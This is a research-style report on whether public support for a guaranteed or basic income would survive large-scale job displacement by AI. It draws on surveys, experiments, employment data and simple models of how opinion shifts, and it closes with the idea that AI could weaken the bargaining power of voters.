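|---|---|---|
| Lost status | Money does not restore a person's standing | Radical right support falls where benefits are higher |
| Misplaced blame | Voters want fewer migrants and imports, not payments | Voters keep the same views when they know machines are the cause |
| Wrong recipients | Benefits go to people out of work, while most exposed workers still have jobs | Benefits paid to people in work make no difference either |
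| Party messages | Parties campaign on immigration and hardly mention machines | Voters turn right even where no party campaigns on immigration |

Kurer (2020) emphasises status. A skilled machine operator is respected in his town, and he loses some of that respect as his trade declines, regardless of how much money he has. This fits the American panel in which white men reacted most strongly to a layoff, and the lasting resentment of people who had found new work. It also fits Mutz's finding about national superiority, since people who feel they are losing status may rely more on their country's status.

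Being replaced by a machine may hurt a person's pride less than being replaced by another person. In experiments, people who imagine losing their own job tend to prefer losing it to a robot, because being compared with a robot threatens their self-image less. They also see the robot as a greater threat to their economic future. If so, displacement by AI might do less damage to status than past competition from abroad, and more damage to incomes, which benefits can replace. This may not hold when software takes over a whole profession, because its members would lose a shared identity as well as their jobs.

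The idea that people blame immigrants for jobs lost to machines has less support than its popularity suggests. Respondents in Zhang's and Ladreit's studies held much the same views on immigration after learning that machines had caused job losses, although a short text is a weak test of beliefs that people have held for years. Party messages could explain where those beliefs came from. Wu points out that Hillary Clinton was the only major American presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge automation, and that her campaign website mentioned it only six times. Voters therefore had little chance to support a party with a plan for automation.

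Benefits may also have been too small. Gallego and colleagues cite Swank and Betz (2003), who found that countries with more generous welfare states turned less to populism in earlier decades. Those countries differ from others in many respects, so the benefits may not be the cause, but the finding is some evidence that money can reduce a backlash. Or the benefits may have gone to the wrong people. Unemployment benefits, for example, do nothing for a bank clerk who still has her job but expects her branch to close in three years.

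A UBI would pay that clerk now, so it might reassure people not covered by unemployment benefits. But if the main problem is lost status, it would do little to reduce her resentment. No country has yet combined a UBI with rapid automation, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

### What may be different about generative AI

The Spanish experiments date from 2018 and Ladreit's from the late summer of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Most respondents probably imagined a factory robot when they thought of a machine taking someone's job. Even the risk estimates in Wu's study put creative work, such as fashion design, at fairly low risk from computers.

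Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effect of using generative AI rather than just reading about it. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

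In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT were no more afraid for their own jobs and had a better opinion of AI. Yet they supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers had expected support for social policy to rise because people would fear for themselves. They suggest instead that users saw the technology as good for them but disruptive for others, and wanted the government to help those who would lose out through no fault of their own.

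These results are more encouraging than those of the robot experiments, and seeing what a system can do may be more persuasive than reading a news story. But the new explanation came after the results, and the survey did not compare displaced workers with other claimants. Every participant already had a ChatGPT account when most people had never used the technology, so they were more likely than most to expect to benefit from it. Users in 2026 have much stronger systems that can do whole projects, not just improve an email, so they may find it harder to believe that their own jobs are safe.

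The politics of AI may also resemble the politics of trade more closely than the politics of robots did. For *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,000 people to compare opinions of the two. They argue that these opinions have common foundations, because both AI and globalization are expected to lower prices and create jobs but displace some workers. A backlash against trade took shape once politicians campaigned against it. Politicians never campaigned against robots in this way, which could partly explain the mild reactions in the experiments.

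In the American study of fault, respondents were more forgiving of workers who lost a job to technology than of those who lost one to another American. Generative AI could also blur that distinction. An office that adopts AI may keep the two employees who use it best and dismiss the other eight. A stranger could say that the eight lost their jobs to software, or that they lost them to more capable colleagues. Employers and politicians who want to limit benefits would have good reason to prefer the second description.

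## What do people now say about AI job loss and guaranteed income?

Since the release of ChatGPT, pollsters have asked people about AI, jobs and income support, most often in the United States. Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs. In a Napolitan News Service (2025) poll published in December 2025, 77% of registered voters were concerned that AI would take jobs, up from 70% in July and 68% in June 2023. Only 27% thought it would create more jobs than it eliminated in the long run. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans in September 2026 wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop.

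People do not necessarily care much about AI when they vote. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January 2026 and found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that a real backlash, in which voters demand specific punitive policies, is still a long way off. If people rarely think about an issue, their answers may depend heavily on a poll's wording.

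### Why polls on basic income disagree

In 2018, Gallup and Northeastern University found that 48% of Americans supported a UBI to help people who lose work to AI, while 52% opposed it. Writers still quote this result, but it predates the release of ChatGPT by more than four years.

Politicians and companies have since proposed several kinds of payment, which differ in who would pay and who would receive the money. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes two. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, announced an "AI dividend" that would work as insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI.

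The table compares support for several such ideas, including results from the Spanish and American experiments on displaced workers.

| Proposal | Who answered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A basic income, as a response to new technology | 27 countries, 2024 | Just over half |
| Government compensation for workers whose company replaces them | Spain, 2018 | About 57% |
| Financial assistance for displaced workers | United States, 2022 | About three quarters |
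| AI companies give half their stock to a public fund | United States, June 2026 | Nearly 70% |
| The same fund, with Senator Bernie Sanders named as a backer | United States, June 2026 | 64% |

Support is lowest for paying everyone, which fits the research on deservingness, since a UBI would also go to the rich and to people who have never looked for work. But the gap is not purely an effect of wording, because the surveys covered different people, countries and years. The Spanish figure for displaced workers is not much higher than the international figure for a basic income.

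The two results on AI companies' stock come from the research firm Verasight, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). They are weak evidence of support for an income guarantee, because making AI companies give up half their stock has no obvious cost for most respondents, and supporters might want a public fund to spend the proceeds on something other than cash payments, such as hospitals.

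Polls also differ in whether they let people say they are unsure. Suppose 40% of the public favours a UBI, 31% opposes it and 29% has no settled view. A pollster who offers "not sure" will report 40% support. A pollster who makes everybody choose could report anything from 40% to 69%, depending on which way the undecided lean. Uncertainty on that scale is realistic, since 29% of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society.

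Respondents may also prefer another kind of help. Fortune (2026) reports a Milken/Harris poll in which workers wanted help to get through the transition, "not a check to sit it out". They supported wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay. Because it pays only people who have gone back to work, it avoids the suspicion that recipients are not trying, but it would not help people who cannot find another job.

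### Retraining beats income support

The broadest American comparison of policies, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), found that work programmes were more popular than income support. Blue Rose tested 79 ideas for CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to either support or oppose it. Of the 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents, and the twelve most popular each had at least 70% support.

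CSAIP sorted the policies into four groups. Labour market and workforce policies, such as retraining and job programmes, had significantly more support than the other three groups, which were income support and safety nets, taxation, and ownership and governance. A guaranteed income therefore belongs to one of the less popular groups, but a single policy can be more or less popular than its group. Within income support, Americans strongly supported compensation for workers hit by automation and a stronger version of the existing safety net.

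Proposals that mentioned AI seem to have done worse than those that did not. A majority supported 31 of the 48 policies that mentioned it directly. Since everyone had to choose a side, any policy with net approval had majority support, so 30 of the other 31 policies must have won a majority. This does not show that mentioning AI makes a policy unpopular, because CSAIP had included general economic proposals as a baseline, and many of those may have been more familiar. But the results give no reason to think that linking an income guarantee to AI would win it more support.

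*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacked another Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because its last slide identified the rhetoric that most increased support for Democrats. A pollster with that aim might choose wording that makes intervention sound attractive. This would distort the overall level of support more than the order of the policies, unless the wording favoured some policies over others. A pollster on the left also has no obvious reason to want retraining to beat income support.

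A one-sentence counterargument is a mild test, because opponents of a guaranteed income would have months in a real campaign to talk about its cost and its recipients. CSAIP describes the survey as a starting point and warns that some policies large enough to address the problem would struggle to win public support.

### What people who fear AI want

Surveys of the whole public can hide the views of people who think their own jobs are at risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first asked people about AI's threat to their own jobs in the 2024 round of its Risks That Matter survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. About 35% thought an AI tool such as ChatGPT was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was much the same at every level of education, whereas earlier waves of automation mostly threatened people with less schooling.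 It varied far more between countries, from about 20% in Austria and Estonia to more than half in Turkey and South Korea.

The table shows estimated support for four responses to new technology, adjusted for education, income, job security, sex and age. A robot tax is a tax on firms that use machines in place of workers.

| Policy | People who fear losing their job to AI | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
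| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Retraining | About 53% | More than 60% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Slightly lower |

Earlier studies had mostly found that people who worried about automation wanted better unemployment benefits. In this survey, people who feared AI were more likely to support a robot tax and, to a lesser extent, a basic income. Unemployment benefits usually run out, so they may look inadequate to someone who doubts there will be another job.

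People who feared AI were less keen on retraining, probably because it takes a long time to help and they could not be sure which skills would still be useful. Even so, more than half of them supported it, about as many as supported a basic income. Some of the support for retraining may come from people who expect others to need it.

The five-point difference on basic income is small. If fear causes people to support it, and everyone came to fear for their job instead of about a third, average support would rise by only about three points, from 52% to 55%. By the same calculation, support for a robot tax would rise by about eight points. Both estimates may be too high, since the OECD asked about fear and policy at the same time. People who already distrust big companies, for example, might be more inclined both to fear AI and to want to tax it.

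People who thought that many welfare recipients do not deserve their benefits were less likely to support a basic income or higher unemployment benefits, but more likely to support retraining and a robot tax. They seem to want the government to keep people in work, either by preparing them for other jobs or by making it more expensive to replace them. If fear of AI spreads among these voters, they may press for slowing the technology down but offer little extra support for paying the people it displaces. People on lower incomes were more favourable to a basic income.

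Fear also mattered less in countries that already spent a lot on social programmes, where people who feared for their jobs were less inclined to want higher unemployment benefits or a basic income than equally fearful people in countries that spent less. This resembles the thermostatic response. Support for a robot tax was high among people who feared AI, however much their country spent. The difference may arise because generous benefits reassure people about their income but don't protect their jobs. The data cover only 27 countries in one year, so other national differences could account for the pattern.

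### Forecasts do little to change minds

If fear of AI increases support for a guaranteed income, telling people that AI will soon take their jobs should also increase that support. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, in an experiment that UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing, with each group given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast.

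The forecast dates barely changed when people expected jobs to disappear, or how much they supported retraining and a UBI. Taken together, the three groups who read a forecast were modestly more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that respondents may have found that date more believable than the earlier ones.

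The experiment measured how much a short text changed people's worry, and many of them may have been worried already, so the result does not support the headline of the university's summary, which implies that people are unworried. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on people's policy views. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a five-point difference in support for a UBI could easily be due to chance.

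Expecting job losses is also a weak substitute for losing a job. The rise in support for welfare spending among people who lost jobs in Margalit's panel was much larger than any difference in the OECD survey between people who feared AI and those who did not. This comparison is rough because the questions differed. Very few people in the current surveys have lost a job to AI, so the surveys cannot show what the rest would think if they did, or how people who keep their jobs would react to paying for millions who lose theirs.

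Seeing what AI can do may be more persuasive than hearing when it will arrive. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. As in the OECD survey, people who felt threatened seemed more interested in restraining the technology than in payments.

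### Why AI had not divided voters

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), examines why parties had said so little about AI. Its review of earlier research includes the videos of language models at work. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene, but only 24% knew that language models work by prediction.

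The other respondents read a statement by an invented politician. In an optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. In a pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. All respondents then said whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

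| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists became more concerned about job losses after reading the balanced or pessimistic version, while pessimists demanded less intervention after reading the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues argue that this gives parties little reason to campaign on AI. A party usually gains from an issue that stirs up its own side, but these messages moved people towards the middle and made some less willing to act. It is also unclear who will win and lose from AI in the long run, so a party cannot easily tell which voters to court.

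Their explanation fits the optimistic and balanced messages better than the pessimistic one, which increased demand for intervention without clearly reducing anyone's willingness to sign. On these results, a party could have gained something by campaigning on job losses, with little risk. But the gain might not have lasted. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the messages no longer affected their policy views.

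The experiment's results are not very encouraging for supporters of a guaranteed income. All three statements increased support for redistribution by similar small amounts, even the optimistic one, which presented AI as good for workers. The redistribution category also combined a universal income with minimum wages, unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour, so the increase may have had little to do with a guaranteed income.

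The invented politician belonged to no party, which is an important limit because voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from the party they trust. The statements also increased polarisation among some groups, including people who were neither working nor studying and people in occupations highly exposed to AI. Battiston and colleagues examined many groups, so one or two such results could be due to chance. If they are real, AI could become more divisive as more people lose work to it.

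By early 2026, American voters had begun to divide by party over AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 47% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on the national economy over the next ten years, and 13% expected a positive one. Republicans were evenly split, with 27% on each side. Some of this gap may have little to do with AI, because people tend to be gloomier about the economy when the other party holds the White House. But politicians had also started to take positions. Verasight's respondents became only slightly less favourable to the public stock fund when they learned that Sanders, a divisive figure, supported it, but a long campaign by both parties could have a much larger effect.

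### Would people give up work for a guaranteed income?

A guaranteed income might replace a displaced worker's pay without replacing the other things the job provided. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tried to measure how much that would matter by asking people what it would take for them to quit. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported it.

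The 7,106 respondents who had jobs considered a guaranteed income for leaving work voluntarily. They would also keep benefits such as health care and pensions. The offer started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120%. A slight majority would have quit for 80% of their salary or less. About 65% would have quit for 90%, and about 75% for their full salary. One in five refused even 120%.

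In each of the three Western countries, 16% to 18% of respondents refused, compared with almost 29% in India. The Indian respondents were much more urban and educated than the country's workforce, so their answers are weak evidence about India as a whole. In the full sample, 21% of low earners and 22% of high earners refused.

Jacobs's model shows why someone might refuse a full salary:

*income needed to quit = current pay + (other value of working − other value of not working) / value of an extra unit of money*

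"Other value" means everything apart from money, such as purpose, companionship and status. A worker who gets more of these from her job than from life outside it will want more than her current pay to leave, while one who would rather have the free time will settle for less. For example, a worker who would quit for 80% of her pay is willing to give up a fifth of it to stop working. By this measure, most people in the survey would be better off without their jobs if they kept their full salaries, even though many of them valued work for more than money.

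Jacobs also divided workers by what they valued most about having a job. The median in the table includes workers who refused every offer.

| Main reason for valuing work | Share of workers classified | Median income needed to quit | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 90% of salary | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
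| Community at work | 23% | 80% | 51% would volunteer or care for others |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 70% | 55% would start a business or seek other work |

These motives explain only a small part of the difference between workers. Among people who accepted one of the offers, those who valued purpose wanted about two percentage points more than those who valued pay, after adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics. The difference grew to five or six points when Jacobs included people who refused every offer.

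Workers who care most about status would give up their jobs for surprisingly little money. If benefits fail to prevent a backlash because money does not restore lost status, these workers should demand the most. Jacobs suggests that they would use the income to seek recognition elsewhere, which fits their plans to start businesses or find other jobs. Those plans would be much harder to carry out in a jobless boom, though people who planned to volunteer or look after relatives could still do so.

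Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after a large AI shock but would not be enough. A fifth of workers refused every offer, which is good evidence that cash alone would leave some people feeling worse off, even if it replaced their full pay. Their refusal doesn't show that they would oppose an income guarantee, since people who love their jobs may still want to be sure of an income if they lose them.

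Jacobs's offer was also not a UBI. It required people to quit their jobs, while a UBI would let them keep working. It was also proportional to salary, which makes it more like generous unemployment insurance. For someone earning $60,000 a year, the lowest offer was worth $36,000, three times as much as a UBI of $1,000 a month. Most workers would have refused a payment that small if it meant leaving their jobs, so if they were displaced and had only a modest UBI, they would lose a great deal of money as well as whatever else they valued about work.

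Workers in the survey who thought AI more likely to replace them would also accept lower salaries, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs cannot tell whether the threat lowered their demands or whether pessimistic people both expect to lose their jobs and ask for less. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, political pessimism increased most in those who valued work for more than its pay. They also became more likely to see the political system as rigged in Britain, the only country where the survey included that question.

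All of these workers were imagining that they would choose to leave their jobs, a choice that displaced workers would not have. A person who leaves her job for 80% of her salary can tell her neighbours that she got a good deal. If her employer replaces her with software and the government pays her the same amount, she did not choose to leave, and some of those neighbours may resent paying for her income.

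## How fast could support for an income guarantee erode?

Up to the end of 2026, AI seems mainly to have made some jobs harder to get, though most Americans expect it to destroy jobs. If an income guarantee were introduced in the next few years, fairly few displaced workers would probably rely on it at first. Whether it kept its support would depend on how fast that number grew and what happened to everyone else's income.

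### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest sign of trouble is among young Americans. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare people aged 22 to 25 in different occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

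Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

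In France, too, the change shows up in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not clearly differ between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the overall effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of AI.

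The Canadian evidence is harder to interpret. A Statistics Canada study, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or made people more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. But the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations because unemployed people in those occupations had more trouble finding work. It measured the rise from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

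National unemployment figures show no AI shock. The American rate was 4.4% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and had fallen to 4.0% by November 2026. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. However, low immigration means that the country needs fewer new jobs. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), thinks recent job growth of about 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. In Canada the rate was 6.4% in November, down 0.3 points in a month, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey,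 November 2026* (2026).

If AI keeps reducing hiring more than it causes layoffs, many of the people it harms will never have lost a job. Margalit's panel measured how Americans reacted to losing a job, and it is unclear whether young people react the same way when nobody hires them. Others may also judge these young people more harshly than laid-off workers, since they have paid few contributions and cannot point to an employer who dismissed them.

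### How quickly opinion has moved before

After past shocks, opinion has taken from a few months to several years to change. The speeds in the table are not forecasts for AI, because each comes from one or a few countries and from a shock that ended or was much smaller than mass job displacement.

| What changed | Size of the change | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Softer British views of claimants in the first lockdown | Mostly or entirely gone | A few months |
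| German workers' increased support for the unemployed in the pandemic | More than half gone | Six months |
| British belief that migrants are good for the economy | 50% to 39% | One year (2022 to 2023) |
| Britons who put the unemployed first for extra benefit spending | 16% to 10% | Two years (1993 to 1995) |
| British support for higher taxes and spending | 55% to 36% | Three years (2022 to 2025) |
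| Gains of right-of-centre parties after the crises of 1929 and 2008 | Mostly gone | Three years |
| Effect of a layoff on Americans' views of unauthorized immigrants | No longer detectable | About four years |

Sympathy faded fastest when it came from a sudden emergency. Hostility after a shock can also fade, but it took longer in these examples.

The British state grew sharply in 2020, but NatCen found that voters turned against higher taxes and spending only after 2022. Support then fell by 15 points in two years and by another four in the third. It fell on both sides of politics, by 22 points among supporters of the Conservatives and Reform UK and by 17 among supporters of Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens.

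At that pace, a guarantee that began with 60% support would lose its majority in less than two years. But only 19% of Britons wanted to cut both taxes and spending. Voters could therefore stop wanting to expand a guarantee long before most of them wanted to cut it.

### When the displaced outweigh everyone else

People who lose their work may become more supportive of benefits while everyone else becomes less so. Suppose a share *s* of adults lose their work and their support rises by *g* percentage points, while support among the rest falls by *d* points. Total support changes by:

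*change = s × g − (1 − s) × d*

The gain and the loss cancel out when:

*d = g × s / (1 − s)*

The middle column of the table uses 23.5 points, the midpoint of Margalit's estimates for Americans who lost a job. The last column assumes a reaction less than half as strong.

| Share of adults who lose their work | Fall among the rest that cancels the gain, if *g* is 23.5 | The same, if *g* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
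| 5% | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 23.5 points | 10 points |

British support for higher taxes and spending fell by 19 points after 2022. If support for an income guarantee fell that much among people who had not lost their work, then by the same formula about 45% of adults would have to lose theirs to offset the drop.

The fall among the rest is unlikely to stay the same as more people lose their work, because those still working may have to pay more. Suppose that taxes on wages fund the whole guarantee and that only displaced people receive it. Each remaining worker then pays for *s* / (1 − *s*) of a benefit. That is about a twentieth of a benefit if 5% of adults are out of work, a quarter if 20% are, and a whole one if half are. The same ratio appears in the break-even formula. If workers' support falls in proportion to what they pay, and *k* is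 the fall when each of them pays for one whole benefit, the formula becomes:

*change = s × (g − k)*

So support rises if *g* is larger than *k* and falls if it is smaller. The number of people who lose their work affects only the size of the change. With *g* at 23.5 and *k* at 30, total support falls by 1.3 points if 20% lose their work and by about 3.3 points if half do. Nobody has tested whether support falls in proportion to cost, and people may well tolerate small taxes but oppose large ones. If the assumption is roughly right, though, the source of the money matters more than the number of claimants. A tax on AI companies would reduce what each worker pays, and so would reduce the fall in support however many people lose their work.

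*g* would probably not stay at 23.5 either. If 85% of a group already want more welfare spending, support in that group can rise by at most 15 points. In Margalit's panel, the increase shrank once people found work, so *g* might last longer if they never found any. But it could still shrink if they got used to living on benefits or gave up on politics.

Margalit measured support for welfare spending in general, not for an income guarantee. In the OECD survey, people who feared losing their job to AI were only about five points more likely than others to favour a basic income. Fearing a layoff is a weaker experience than going through one, but the result suggests that 23.5 may be too high for a basic income.

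Some people who keep their jobs may also become more sympathetic because a partner, parent or friend has lost theirs. Finns with an unemployed spouse viewed people on social assistance more favourably. Suppose a worker has four people close to her and job losses are random. The chance that at least one of the four is out of work is about 19% when 5% of adults have lost their jobs, and 59% when 20% have. But job losses cluster in certain occupations and families, so many workers would know several displaced people and others would know none.

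This kind of contact may already be common. In an August 2026 survey, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had (cited in Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Many of them may be mistaken about the cause, but the belief probably affects their political views more than the actual cause does.

### Three paths for the economy

How people in work react will also depend on whether the economy is growing. In the Dutch surveys behind *Going with the Flow?*, solidarity with the unemployed was higher when unemployment was high but lower when output was falling. The predicted reaction therefore differs for each of three ways AI might reduce employment.

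| Path | Unemployment | Output | What the Dutch results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow losses in a few occupations | Low | Growing | No surge of sympathy |
| Fast slump | High | Falling | Effects in opposite directions |
| Jobless boom | High | Growing | More solidarity |

The United States in late 2026 looks most like the first path, with employment losses among young people in certain occupations but low unemployment overall. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who wrote of the November figures that "most people who want to work already have jobs". A graduate who has sent out two hundred applications would disagree, but a voter who believes it will probably conclude that anyone still without work is not trying very hard.

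British sympathy for the unemployed fell when jobs were easy to find. In 1993, soon after a recession, 16% of people chose the unemployed as their first priority for extra benefit spending, twice the share in 1990. By 2005 it was 2%, according to NatCen. Labour's harsher language about benefits may explain part of the decline, and the unemployed have never regained the priority they had in the early 1990s, even after the 2008 crisis. Still, the decline suggests that sympathy can almost disappear during a long period of growth.

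Slow job losses also give politicians less reason to act. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reported that AI had eliminated more than 115,000 jobs in 2026 by early June. Even if that count is right, it is fewer than one in a thousand American workers. The people who lost these jobs are scattered across the country, unlike the workers of a closed factory, and unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk. But taxpayers would have little reason to object to the cost of an income guarantee with few claimants, so the threat to support would come mainly from dislike of the people receiving it.

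In a fast slump, perhaps after a collapse in AI investment, the cost of an income guarantee would rise just as tax revenue fell. Since the Dutch reaction to falling output faded sooner than the reaction to unemployment, the guarantee would probably be in most danger at the start of a slump and might regain support later. By then, a government elected in the first year may already have cut it.

Uunk and van Oorschot found no clear sign that solidarity fell especially among middle earners when high unemployment coincided with a weak economy. Their data included only a few downturns, though, so they could easily have missed such an effect. Middle earners might still be the first to withdraw support for an income guarantee, since they would pay much of the bill without expecting to claim.

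Many Americans expect a jobless boom. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults, reported by Berkowitz, people who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who doubted it would create more jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by about 30 points. The Dutch results are encouraging for this scenario, since voters would see that work was scarce and that the country could afford to help.

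But the Dutch benefits were tied to a worker's earlier wage or to the minimum wage, so they did not fall far behind other people's incomes. A UBI might, if it were fixed in money terms. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that such a payment would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. If average income grew by 10% a year, the payment would lose half its value relative to that income in just over seven years, or in less than four if growth were 20%. Even without a boom, inflation at the recent American rate of 3.7% would cut its purchasing power by 30% in ten years.

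A guarantee can therefore shrink while most people still say they support it and no politician proposes a cut. Linking the payment to national income or capital income would prevent this. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to resist such a link and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their own incomes.

In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, French firms expected AI to make them more productive and to reduce employment moderately over three years, but did not expect their prices to fall significantly. In an experiment by Magistro and colleagues, lower prices did the most to make automation seem fair. If the gains go to profits instead, voters may become angrier at AI companies even in a boom, though not necessarily more willing to support displaced workers.

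### Could the recipients outvote everyone else?

Some people might expect the guarantee to be safe once most adults depend on it, since no party could win an election by promising to cut it. Judging by employment figures alone, the US is not far from such a majority. In November 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 16 and over were working or looking for work, and 4% of those were unemployed, so about 59% had a job. If one worker in six lost their job, adults without paid work would outnumber those with it.

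They would not form a single group, however. Most adults without jobs today are retired, studying or looking after a family, and many of them do not think they have much in common with the unemployed. Some may even compete with the unemployed for public money, as disabled people seemed to in Britain in 2020. A pensioner who thinks a guarantee will lead to a smaller state pension has good reason to vote against it.

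Not all recipients would vote, either. Migrants without citizenship usually cannot vote in national elections, and unemployed and low-income people tend to vote less than others. If 50% of eligible recipients and 70% of other eligible adults voted, recipients would have to make up 58% of eligible adults to cast half the votes.

A UBI is a good test of the idea that a majority will vote for its own financial interest. Suppose a flat tax on all income pays for equal payments to everyone. Each person then gains or loses:

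*net gain = tax rate × (average income − own income)*

Everyone with a below-average income would gain financially from a UBI. Because a few very high incomes pull up the average, that is well over half of adults in practically every country. This leaves out the benefits that a UBI might replace and any effect on how much people work. If voters followed their financial interest, a UBI would be popular, yet Growiec and colleagues note that no country has permanently adopted one. Voters evidently also care about who deserves the money, doubt that a UBI can be funded, or choose parties for other reasons.

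Defending a payment that people already receive may be easier than winning a new one. British pensions have become more generous even though pensioners are a minority and the share of Britons who put pensions first for extra benefit spending fell from 61% in 2005 to 34% in 2025. Pensioners vote in large numbers, care a great deal about this one benefit, and have the sympathy of younger people who expect to retire. Even if displaced workers were numerous, they would need at least some of these advantages to protect an income guarantee.

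### Votes without bargaining power

A more basic objection, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes, is that votes may lose their power if nobody needs the voters' work. Governments have long depended on ordinary people to produce goods, pay taxes and serve in armies, which has given those people influence even between elections. If AI does the work and AI companies provide the revenue, governments can give less weight to what ordinary people want. Officials and companies could bring this about by handing one task after another to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, without any AI system rebelling or anyone abolishing elections.

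Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists describe in some oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because its income does not depend on what they earn. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. A UBI would not solve the problem by itself, since its recipients would depend on people who had little to gain from paying them.

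How serious this is depends on whether AI can do all the necessary work or only most of it. In a simple model by Growiec and colleagues, output requires physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and mental work, which people or AI can do. As long as some essential tasks need people, labour keeps a stable share of national income however good AI becomes at the rest, because those tasks limit total output. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

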